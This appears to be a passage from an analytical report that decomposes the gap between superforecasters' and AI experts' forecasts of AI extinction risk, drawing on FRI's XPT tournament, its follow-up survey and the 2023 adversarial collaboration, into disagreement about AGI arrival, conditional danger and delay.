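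In the survey, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, whereas in the tournament, the superforecasters who answered the Bostrom question gave it a 21% chance by 2050. These forecasts don't contradict each other because the definitions of AGI differ, and Bostrom could announce AGI long before cheap machines can replace all human labour. The difference does show how much the probability of AGI arriving depends on its definition.

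### Twenty-three experts

The expert medians come from only 23 people. If they were a random sample from a larger population of AI experts, a 95% confidence interval for that population's median would run from the 7th-lowest answer to the 17th-lowest, which is close to the middle half of the group. The experts also disagreed widely. In the tournament, most of their answers on AI extinction by 2100 lay between one in a thousand and near certainty. They had volunteered for the tournament, stayed to the end and then answered an unpaid survey, so they were not a random sample.

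Even the larger group's median can shift depending on who answers the survey. The survey figures leave out ten of the 88 superforecasters who gave forecasts on AI extinction in the tournament. Removing ten people can move the median by at most five places in the ranking, but that was enough to lower it from 0.38% to 0.225%.

Plausible changes to the experts' numbers show roughly how much this could affect the split. If the AI experts had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 25%, the median for experts in all fields, instead of 20%, arrival's share of the gap would rise to 27% on the log-ratio method and 31% on the symmetric one. If they had said 30% for AGI and 3% for extinction given AGI, the shares would be 43% and 44%. With that 3% conditional risk, an arrival probability of 39% would make arrival half of the gap. So a different two dozen experts could have made arrival look about twice as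 important. For arrival to be the larger part, they would have had to expect AGI much sooner, see much less danger in it, or some of both.

### No pay, no debate, and a new chatbot

Respondents answered the survey alone and without pay, whereas the tournament had prizes, teams and written explanations. Pay matters less than the other differences, because FRI never rewarded participants' own long-range forecasts in the tournament either. The main difference is that survey respondents were under no pressure to explain their answers and defend them to colleagues. If they had been, someone might have noticed that the experts' answers on growth were contradictory.

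However, the respondents had just spent months arguing about AI, and the growth question gives a rough check on whether the survey's looser format changed their answers. Superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The AI experts' median fell from 25% to 5%, but only five of them answered in the tournament, compared with 23 in the survey, so it is impossible to tell whether the drop reflects changed minds or the different sample.

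Timing is a bigger concern because OpenAI released ChatGPT while the survey was open. All respondents had forecast total AI extinction risk before the release, but some may have tried ChatGPT before giving their arrival probabilities and conditional risks. This matters little for the two-part split, which uses only survey answers, unless one group answered later or reacted more strongly than the other. It matters more for the three-part version, which subtracts the product of arrival probability and conditional risk from the tournament total. If ChatGPT raised either estimate, the product is too large relative to the total, and the calculated risk without AGI by 2070 is too low.

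The superforecasters hardly changed their answer on growth, which suggests that ChatGPT had barely affected their views on that subject by then. Their arrival forecasts are now out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by June 2026 the median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, under a definition limited mainly to non-physical work.

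### Did the experts copy the number they were shown?

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the briefing material had partly shaped the experts' forecasts. For the AI questions, it listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys. Four gave 5%, and the others gave 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay near it, which psychologists call anchoring. The experts' medians, 3% for AI extinction and 6% for extinction given AGI, are both near 5%. Several of the listed estimates also came from people in the effective altruism movement, so they were hardly independent.

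If anchoring inflated the experts' view of the danger, some of the disagreement that the split attributes to conditional risk would have come from the briefing. But the superforecasters had the same material and ended up far below 5%. The objection therefore works only if the experts were much more suggestible, and its proponents do argue that superforecasters are better at resisting such influences. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement, replied that most of the experts had already formed considered views, so the way FRI asked the question was less likely to change their answers. A critic answered that the public's estimates had moved by six orders of magnitude when FRI changed the presentation. Even a much weaker effect among experts could be large.

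One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, thought the briefing had instead kept estimates down. This person suspected that others had treated the highest published estimates, around 10%, as the extreme position and didn't want to go above them.

Nobody has tested whether the briefing anchored these experts, but the split can show how much anchoring would matter. Suppose that without the briefing the experts would have put extinction given AGI at 2%, a third of what they reported, and that the superforecasters' answers were unaffected. The gap between the products would then shrink from 1.07 percentage points to 0.27, so much of the measured disagreement would have been an effect of anchoring. Arrival would explain 38% or 39% of the remaining gap, depending on the method, which is still less than half.

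### Individual answers

The medians don't show whether the superforecasters who expected AGI were also the ones who feared it. Splitting the gap pair by pair would require each person's answers to the post-tournament survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, the public package of data and code for the XPT, contains anonymized forecasts from the tournament and responses from the public, but its description lists no file for that survey.

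A researcher could also do a smaller version of this split with the tournament forecasts. Around 30 superforecasters answered both the Bostrom question and the AI extinction question, so a researcher could check whether those who expected AGI sooner also gave higher probabilities of extinction. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, too few for a useful comparison between the groups.

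The superforecasters' individual forecasts also vary widely, which their median does not show. Excluding answers of exactly zero, their highest estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest. Disagreement about arrival could not produce a range that wide by itself unless some forecasters thought advanced AI almost impossible this century. But the superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2100 was about 75% on the Bostrom question.

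In the individual forecasts, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Expecting AGI by 2070 is no obvious reason to fear nuclear war more, so the pattern suggests that some people think humanity is easier to destroy than others do. That view would affect their conditional risk. Beliefs about AI could still explain part of the correlation, since someone who expects powerful AI soon may also expect it to help terrorists design pathogens.

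## What did the two camps find when they worked together in 2023?

In April and May 2023, FRI tested whether more time and closer discussion would reduce disagreement about AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute, with 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. After eight weeks, the camps still disagreed widely about the danger, but they gave nearly the same probability that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. On those figures, disagreement about arrival explains none of the gap. But they differed by four centuries on when AI would become the main force shaping the future.

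### The participants and their task

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT. In the tournament, all of them had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed FRI or other participants. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. FRI found them through the wider effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

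The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines this as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counts if world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics read essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Both camps argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and each tried to summarize the other's view. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls. The calls gave people far more direct contact than the XPT's written exchanges between strangers.

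FRI considered four possible reasons for the disagreement:

1. The camps had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments.
2. They expected different developments by 2030.
3. They expected different developments in the longer run.
4. They had different outlooks on matters well beyond AI.

### More engagement did not close the gap

| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
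|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.88 percentage points, and the ratio between them fell from 250 to 167 (own calculation). Nearly all the narrowing came from the concerned camp, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of them said they did so because governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to respond.

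The individual forecasts suggest that the debate had even less effect than this. The concerned camp's median fell from 25% to 20% only because one participant moved from 25% to 20% (own calculation). That participant said they lowered their forecast because reactions to AI in recent months had been more serious than expected.

Rosenberg and colleagues therefore reject the first explanation, though they call the evidence against it "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. In a closing survey, each camp could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' list left out the concerned camp's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

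Still, the project largely answers Alexander's objection that XPT participants had hardly encountered the case for AI risk, since these skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and barely changed their views.

People often leave such projects without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among surveyed scholars who had taken part in one, about 34% described updating their beliefs, 24% described no change and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas FRI's participants mostly exchanged arguments about events decades away.

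### Splitting the gap

One participant suggested a survey on AI's long-term outcomes, which provides the probabilities needed to estimate how much of the gap comes from disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive. The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists. The median skeptic gave a 10% chance that nobody would develop such AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 12%. These answers imply arrival probabilities of 90% and 88%, so the skeptics were slightly more confident that powerful AI was coming.

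FRI did not ask for the risk of existential catastrophe given powerful AI. If we assume that a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each camp's final risk by its arrival probability gives the conditional risk (all the splits in this section are own calculations from published medians):

skeptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 = 0.13%

concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 = 22.7%

The symmetric average then divides the gap of 19.88 points as follows:

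arrival part = −2% × 11.4% = −0.23 points

conditional part = 22.6% × 89% = 20.11 points

Disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive accounts for about −1% of the gap between the two camps, which is effectively zero. The minus sign means the gap would have been very slightly wider if the camps had agreed about arrival.

Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive accounts for less than one point of the gap, because the two camps' arrival probabilities are only two points apart. This holds whatever risk each camp attached to weaker AI, so the result hardly depends on the assumption that catastrophe requires powerful AI. That assumption could be wrong, since a weaker system might help someone build a terrible weapon.

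The medians are also rough. The survey offered 11 mutually exclusive outcomes, so each person's answers should add up to 100%, but the skeptics' medians add up to 78% and the concerned camp's to about 92%. Scaling each camp's medians to total 100% puts the probability of powerful AI at 87% in both camps, so this doesn't change the result either.

Counting powerful AI as having arrived only if it is widely deployed makes a small difference. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a coordinated decision to hold back, while the median concerned participant gave 4%. Under this stricter definition, the probability of arrival becomes about 70% for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned group. The share of the gap that comes from disagreement about arrival rises to 9% on the symmetric method and 4% on the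 log-ratio method.

### Explosive growth as the test of arrival

The camps disagreed much more about the economy. FRI asked whether world output would exceed 115% of its previous peak in any year by 2070. This was also the definition of TAI in the post-tournament survey. FRI then asked for the risk of existential catastrophe if this happened, and calculated the risk each participant's answers implied if it didn't.

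| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, with such growth | 0.5% | 26% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, without it | 0.10% | 19.75% |

If we multiply the first two rows and split the difference between the products, disagreement about arrival seems to explain 49% of the gap on the symmetric method and 44% on the log-ratio method. But the products leave out about half of the concerned camp's risk and around nine-tenths of the skeptics'. Including the third row gives a split of the whole gap:

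| Source of the gap | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of explosive growth by 2070 | 1.4 | 6% |
| Risk with such growth | 5.7 | 26% |
| Risk without it | 15.2 | 68% |

Disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive explains 6% of the gap between the two camps, the same share that the post-tournament survey gave for transformative AI (TAI). The concerned camp thought explosive growth was about 20 times as likely as the skeptics did, but this explains little of the gap because the concerned camp saw almost as much danger without explosive growth.

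Participants disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned camp split six to five, with the majority expecting less risk.

One member of that majority put the risk at 1% with explosive growth and 19.8% without it. FRI's definition of explosive growth excluded output from AI outside human control, so this person reasoned that such growth would show that people had learned to control very capable systems. Another concerned participant put the risk at 60% with explosive growth and 13.9% without it, arguing that economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common.

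### 2045 or 2450?

In the survey, both camps also estimated when, if ever, AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This required AI to have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned camp's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

The typical skeptic expected AI to outperform people at almost all mental work this century, but expected people to stay in charge for centuries after that. Rosenberg and colleagues find substantial support for their third explanation, that the camps had different long-run expectations. The camps' forecasts were also much closer when FRI asked about a wider set of harms over a thousand years.

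If "arrival" meant AI displacing humans, disagreement about it could explain a large part of the gap. FRI did not ask for the probability of displacement by 2100, and a median of 2450 shows only that the typical skeptic thought it less than 50% likely by then. Suppose that the concerned camp put it at 88%, the same as for powerful AI, and that catastrophe requires displacement. The table shows how arrival's share would depend on the skeptics' answer:

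| Skeptics' assumed probability of displacement by 2100 | Arrival share (symmetric) | Arrival share (log-ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37% | 25% |
| 10% | 47% | 43% |
| 7% | 50% | 49% |

Counting displacement as arrival would treat part of the disagreement about danger as disagreement about timing. Some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad, but an AI with that much power over people has already overcome most of the obstacles to a catastrophe. Someone who expects people to keep powerful AI under control will give a very late date for displacement, even if they expect the technology itself soon.

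### The search for a crux

In this project, a crux is a question whose answer would change people's estimates of the risk. The participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions. All but the one on explosive growth would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the risk of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. FRI calculated the risk if the answer was no.

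To find the questions most likely to reduce disagreement, FRI calculated a "value of discrimination" for each pair of people from opposite camps:

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [q × disagreement if yes + (1 − q) × disagreement if no]

Here q combines the two people's probabilities of a yes by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive value means the pair should disagree less once they learn the answer, and a negative value means they should disagree more. FRI measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between 0.1% and 1% counts for much more than that between 20% and 20.9%.

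The best shared crux was whether an organization that tests AI models would find, by the end of 2030, that the leading ones had certain dangerous capabilities. FRI asked this in both a quick and a longer version. One or the other was the best crux resolving by 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (concerned):

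| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if the evaluator makes the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability, q, is about 22%. With these numbers, the expected disagreement, measured on a logarithmic scale, falls by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues express as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. Weighting the gaps directly in percentage points gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5% (own calculation).

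The gap would narrow only if the evaluator did not find the capabilities, because Yael would then worry less. If it did find them, both would worry more, but Yael's estimate would rise much further than Blake's.

Even the 5% figure depends on the compromise probability. The expected gap is 20.9 points if Blake's 15% is right, but still 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% is right (own calculation). Under Yael's own probabilities, the possible increase and decrease in Yael's forecast cancel out, as they must for anyone whose forecasts are consistent, and Blake's forecast hardly changes either way.

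FRI concluded that the 2030 questions it examined do not explain most of the disagreement, which counts against the second explanation. But participants forecast the effect of only one answer at a time, so the combined effect of several surprising answers is unknown. Participants may also react differently than they forecast. The concerned participants generally did not expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because of policy news.

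Little of the disagreement between the camps came from questions about ordinary AI progress. The skeptics gave a 70% chance that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030, and the concerned camp gave 65%. The median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% whether or not this happened. Nor did the median estimate in either camp depend on whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. So early news of faster progress would probably not have narrowed their disagreement.

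Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would change their estimates most if the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Concerned participants would change theirs most if at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, halved their own estimates. The second question was expected to widen disagreement by about 10% for the middle pair, because most skeptics would ignore those researchers' opinions.

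Rosenberg and colleagues take this distrust as evidence for their fourth explanation, that the camps have different outlooks beyond AI, including different attitudes to long theoretical arguments. They are least sure of this conclusion because they did not study the participants' views on other subjects. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that concerned participants might trust such arguments only when the subject is AI. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever their general outlook.

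### What choosing opposed camps does to the result

FRI chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, so their disagreement doesn't show how large the gap is between superforecasters and AI experts in general. The camps' final medians differ by a factor of 167, compared with about 8 for AI extinction in the XPT.

The selection of participants probably distorted the concerned side more. Most superforecasters in the XPT met the 1% limit for skeptics, but the median AI expert's forecast of 3% was far below the 10% that FRI was looking for in the concerned group. The concerned participants also came from recommendations, not from the XPT's pool of experts. Two of the skeptics were experts too.

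Choosing participants by their estimates of overall risk also affects the split. If catastrophe requires powerful AI, anyone who puts the overall risk above 10% must also put the conditional risk above 10%. The median AI expert in the post-tournament survey put the risk of extinction given AGI at 6%. Someone with that view would put the overall risk below 10% even if they were certain AGI was coming.

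A large gap also limits the share that disagreement about arrival can explain, because no probability can exceed 100%. Under the log-ratio method, this disagreement would explain half of a 167-fold ratio only if the camps' arrival probabilities differed by a factor of about 13, such as 100% and 8%. For the XPT's eightfold ratio, 100% and 36% would be enough (own calculation). Before anyone answered a question, FRI's choice of participants had therefore made it more likely that disagreement about arrival would explain only a small share of the gap.

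The way the skeptics were selected does not explain their confidence that powerful AI will arrive. Choosing people with low estimates of the risk should, if anything, favour those who doubt its arrival, yet the skeptics' median was 90%. The tournament's superforecasters also thought AGI likely, with a median of about 75% for its arrival by 2100 on the Bostrom question. By the time of the collaboration, the skeptics had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, which may have raised their estimates. At least among these skeptics, low estimates of the danger did not depend on doubting that AI would match people at most mental work this century.

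## Does the answer depend on what counts as advanced AI and how much time is allowed?

The two camps in the 2023 project agreed that powerful AI would probably come this century but were four centuries apart on when AI would displace humans, so whether they disagreed about "arrival" depends on which event counts. The same problem affects the XPT. Under a weak definition, disagreement about arrival explains less than a tenth of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts, and under a strong enough definition it explains all of it. The deadline matters too, because superforecasters expect more of the danger to come after 2100. (All ratios and splits in this section are own calculations from published medians.)

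### Five definitions, from weak to strong

| What counts as arrival | Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system passes four tests | Median year | 2060 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | By 2100 | 75% | 87% |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour (AGI) | By 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| World output exceeds its earlier peak by 15% (TAI) | By 2070 | 3.75% | 15% |
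| AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | Median year | 2450 (2023 skeptics) | 2045 (2023 concerned camp) |

The four tests come from an XPT question about "advanced AI", which nine AI experts answered. A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify the AI, answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The developers have to announce the system, but nobody has to use it. Replacing human labour or speeding up the world economy would also require businesses to adopt AI on a huge scale. This may be why the superforecasters expected a system to pass the tests by 2060 but thought AGI unlikely by 2070.

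Forecasters treated TAI as much harder to reach than AGI, but TAI doesn't have to come later. As *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out, AI could transform the economy by complementing human workers, without outperforming them at everything.

The ratio between the AI experts' and superforecasters' probabilities grows as the definition of advanced AI gets harder to meet. Superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the four tests would be passed by 2120, and AI experts gave the same chance by 2100. If each group's probability rises evenly from its median year to its 95% year, superforecasters gave the tests about a 58% chance of being passed by 2070 and AI experts about 70%. The AI experts' probability is therefore 1.2 times the superforecasters' for the four tests, compared with 1.5 times for AGI and 4 times for TAI.

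### Why a stronger definition makes arrival matter more

Suppose two invented forecasters, A and B, agree that AI can cause extinction only by passing through a series of stages. A puts the overall risk at 0.4% and B at 3%. Each row below uses a different stage as the definition of arrival:

| What counts as arrival | A: arrival | A: risk if it arrives | B: arrival | B: risk if it arrives | Arrival share (log-ratio) |
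|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the tests | 80% | 0.5% | 90% | 3.3% | 6% |
| AI replaces human labour | 40% | 1% | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| AI displaces humans | 4% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 66% |
| AI kills everyone | 0.4% | 100% | 3% | 100% | 100% |

Neither A's nor B's beliefs change from row to row. The later the stage that counts as arrival, the more of their disagreement is about whether AI will arrive, and the less is about the risk of extinction if it does. In the last row, arrival and extinction are the same event, so disagreement about arrival explains the whole gap. If "arrival" meant only that computers exist, A and B would both give it 100%, and it would explain none of the gap.

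The published forecasts partly follow this pattern. When the forecasts move from AGI to TAI, the groups differ more on the probability of arrival, and the ratio between their conditional risks halves. But the experts' own conditional risk also halves. If explosive growth were a later stage on the way to extinction, that risk should have risen, as it does for A and B. The experts apparently thought explosive growth might never happen in the futures that worried them most. TAI is therefore harder to reach than AGI but no closer to extinction, which is why it explains so little of the gap in total risk.

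The Bostrom question uses a weaker definition of advanced AI and has the same deadline as the extinction question, 2100, so there are no later arrivals to account for. If we assume that AI can cause extinction only after Bostrom would call it AGI, we can divide each group's extinction risk by its probability of AGI by 2100. The conditional risk is then about 0.5% (0.38% ÷ 0.75) for superforecasters and about 3.4% (3% ÷ 0.87) for AI experts. Disagreement about arrival explains 9% of the gap on the symmetric method and 7% on the log-ratio method. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, but replacing their 87% with the 85% given by experts in all fields would make both shares smaller.

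None of these definitions is the correct one, but some are more useful than others. To predict whether news about AI progress will bring the groups' views closer together, "arrival" should be something people could observe well before a catastrophe. Displacement of humans comes too late, because the dispute would be nearly over by then. Labour substitution is a reasonable choice. Of the five definitions, it is the only one for which FRI asked both groups a conditional question and the products cover most of the extinction risk.

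### Superforecasters' answers and the compute models

The superforecasters' 3.75% probability of TAI by 2070 is hard to reconcile with their other forecasts. When FRI put the superforecasters' predictions about AI spending and technical progress into two models of when TAI will arrive, both gave far higher probabilities.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built a model that uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of the time. It then uses forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when a developer could afford that much computation. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that, with the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of such a system by 2070.

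The other is the Direct Approach, which the research group Epoch released in 2023. It estimates the required computation from scaling laws, the regular patterns in how AI models improve with more computation. It then combines that estimate with forecasts of algorithmic progress, investment and computing power to give a probability of TAI by each year. In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, FRI gets a 53% probability of TAI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the inputs of experts in all fields. Those experts had given TAI a 16% probability when forecasting it directly.

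These results don't depend on optimistic inputs. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, whereas Cotra expected every 2.5. Even with the most conservative inputs from the superforecasters' ranges, Cotra's model gives a 7% chance of TAI by 2050, nearly twice the chance the superforecasters gave for 2070, 20 years later.

One explanation is that the superforecasters' answers were incoherent. They gave explosive growth a slightly lower probability by 2100 than by 2070. Their answers about AGI also conflict. Hadshar reports that about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can't explain differences this large, though people may have had a looser idea of AGI in mind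 when they were only asked to agree or disagree.

The other explanation is that the forecasters rejected the models. Expecting computation to become cheap is consistent with doubting that it will produce TAI. FRI supplied only the inputs for which it had forecasts, and kept Cotra's and Epoch's estimates of how much computation TAI needs. Several XPT teams doubted that more computation would be enough, and argued that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. Hadshar thinks XPT forecasters would probably not accept the assumptions of Cotra's model.

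The models also answer a different question. Cotra's model estimates when the computation for TAI becomes affordable, and Epoch's estimates when AI reaches human-level performance on a transformative task. Neither requires the world economy to grow by 15% in a year. Forecasts about Bostrom's judgement are a closer match, and there the conflict largely disappears:

| Probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
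|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI (superforecasters) | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 60% |

The superforecasters roughly agreed with the compute model about AI's abilities but gave far lower forecasts of its economic effects. The most likely explanation for most of the difference is that they expected capable AI to transform the economy slowly or not at all, although the contradictory answers suggest that some of it was carelessness.

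Later evidence has made the inputs look too cautious. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra did well on spending and hardware prices but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. The superforecasters' forecast for image recognition implies a gain of about 54% a year. They also expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which was already too low in 2023. More accurate inputs would have widened the difference between the models and the superforecasters' direct answers.

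A superforecaster who accepted the 35% chance of TAI would also have to raise their estimate of the total extinction risk from AI or lower their estimate of the risk if TAI arrives. Multiplying 35% by the superforecasters' 1% conditional risk gives a 0.35% risk of extinction from futures with TAI alone, which is more than the 0.225% they gave for AI extinction in total.

If both groups accepted the Direct Approach figures and kept their conditional risks, disagreement about arrival would explain about 16% of the gap under the TAI definition, instead of 56%. But the drop is partly a result of the method, because FRI ran both groups' inputs through a model with the same assumptions about everything else, which was bound to bring their arrival probabilities closer together.

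### Later deadlines bring the groups closer

In the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of AI extinction was about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but 8 times for 2100. For AI catastrophe, the ratio fell from 35 to just under 6. In percentage points, however, both gaps were larger for 2100, because both groups saw much more risk by 2100 than by 2030.

Later arrival could help explain the falling ratios, but in a simple calculation it accounts for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the 2.62-point gap in risk by 2100. The calculation delays the AI experts' whole forecast by 14 years, the difference between the groups' median dates for passing the four tests. The experts' risk by 2100 then equals their original risk by 2086, which is between about 2.3% and 2.5%, depending on how the risk grows between 2050 and 2100. That is still far above the superforecasters' 0.38%.

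The same delay makes a much bigger difference to the risk by 2050, lowering the experts' 1.1% to between 0.07% and 0.34% and removing at least 70% of the gap in percentage points. This is because 14 years is half of the 28 years to 2050 but less than a fifth of the 78 years to 2100. Studies that ask about extinction in the next few decades should therefore find that disagreement about arrival explains more of the gap than it did in the XPT's forecasts for 2100.

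The survey after the tournament separates timing from arrival more directly, because FRI asked for a second forecast of extinction given advanced AI, with a deadline of 2200. Hadshar gives the medians:

| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
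| By 2200, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters place two-thirds of the extinction risk through 2200 after 2100, while the AI experts place only a seventh of it there. With the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, multiplying arrival probability by conditional risk gives 0.39% for the superforecasters and 1.4% for the experts. Disagreement about arrival then accounts for about a third of the difference, up from about a fifth, even though neither group's arrival forecast has changed.

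If the superforecasters were thinking of extinction from any cause, some of their increase is unrelated to AI. But another century of the non-AI risk implied by their tournament forecasts would add only about 0.8 points, less than half of the 2-point increase.

### A thousand years, and a wider set of harms

The camps in the 2023 project came closest to agreeing when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider set of outcomes. Besides extinction, these outcomes included AI cutting the human population by more than half, and a collapse in well-being in which people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with 5.7 in 2020–2022. Over a thousand years, the median skeptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

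Rosenberg and colleagues also report forecasts for the wider set by 2100, so the two changes can be made one at a time:

| Outcome and period | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the bad outcomes in 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

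The wider set of outcomes accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in the ratio on a logarithmic scale. Measured in percentage points, the wider set increases the gap, and only the longer period narrows it. FRI didn't ask about existential catastrophe alone over a thousand years, so it isn't possible to make the changes in the opposite order and average the results.

The agreement on the wider set of outcomes is partly superficial, because the camps feared different things. Nearly all of the skeptics' 7.6% came from outcomes other than extinction. They gave a 4% chance to their largest worry, that people would use AI to make life miserable by 2100, for example through a surveillance state. The concerned camp gave that 2%, and gave 12% to powerful AI intentionally causing extinction.

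The effect of time is easier to interpret:

| When a bad outcome occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The skeptics were more worried than the concerned camp about every period after 2100. If no bad outcome occurs before 2100, these medians imply a risk in the following century of about 13% for the skeptics and 5% for the concerned camp, so the difference isn't only due to the concerned camp expecting the harm to have happened already. The concerned camp seems to have thought that the next few decades were the dangerous period and that people would be fairly safe if they survived it. The exact figures are shaky, since the skeptics' three medians add up to almost 40% while their direct answer for the whole thousand years implies 30%.

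### Delay is a third source of disagreement

Some skeptics expected such a long wait after powerful AI because they thought that some important tasks would still need people even if AI could do 95% of mental work, and that robots would take longer to develop than software. Others doubted that businesses would adopt it quickly. One skeptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because AI would need time to become dangerous after it arrived, and then a long time to kill everyone.

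A person who thinks this way can agree with the AI experts that AGI will arrive by 2070, and even that it will probably be dangerous eventually, but still give a low risk of extinction by 2100. A two-part split counts this as disagreement about conditional risk. It can be separated by treating the 2200 forecast as a rough measure of the eventual danger:

risk by 2100 = arrival probability × risk by 2200 if AGI arrives × share of that risk falling before 2100

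superforecasters: 13% × 3% × 1/3 = 0.13%

AI experts: 20% × 7% × 6/7 = 1.2%

The log-ratio method then splits the gap between the products into three parts, and averaging over every order of the three factors gives almost the same result:

| Source of the gap | Log-ratio | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AGI arrives by 2070 | 19% | 21% |
| How dangerous it is by 2200 | 38% | 38% |
| How much of the danger comes before 2100 | 42% | 42% |

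Delay explains slightly more of the gap than any other part, but this estimate depends on small round numbers. If the superforecasters' median for 2200 had been 2% instead of 3%, delay would explain 24% of the gap on the log-ratio method, eventual danger would explain 56%, and arrival's share would stay the same.

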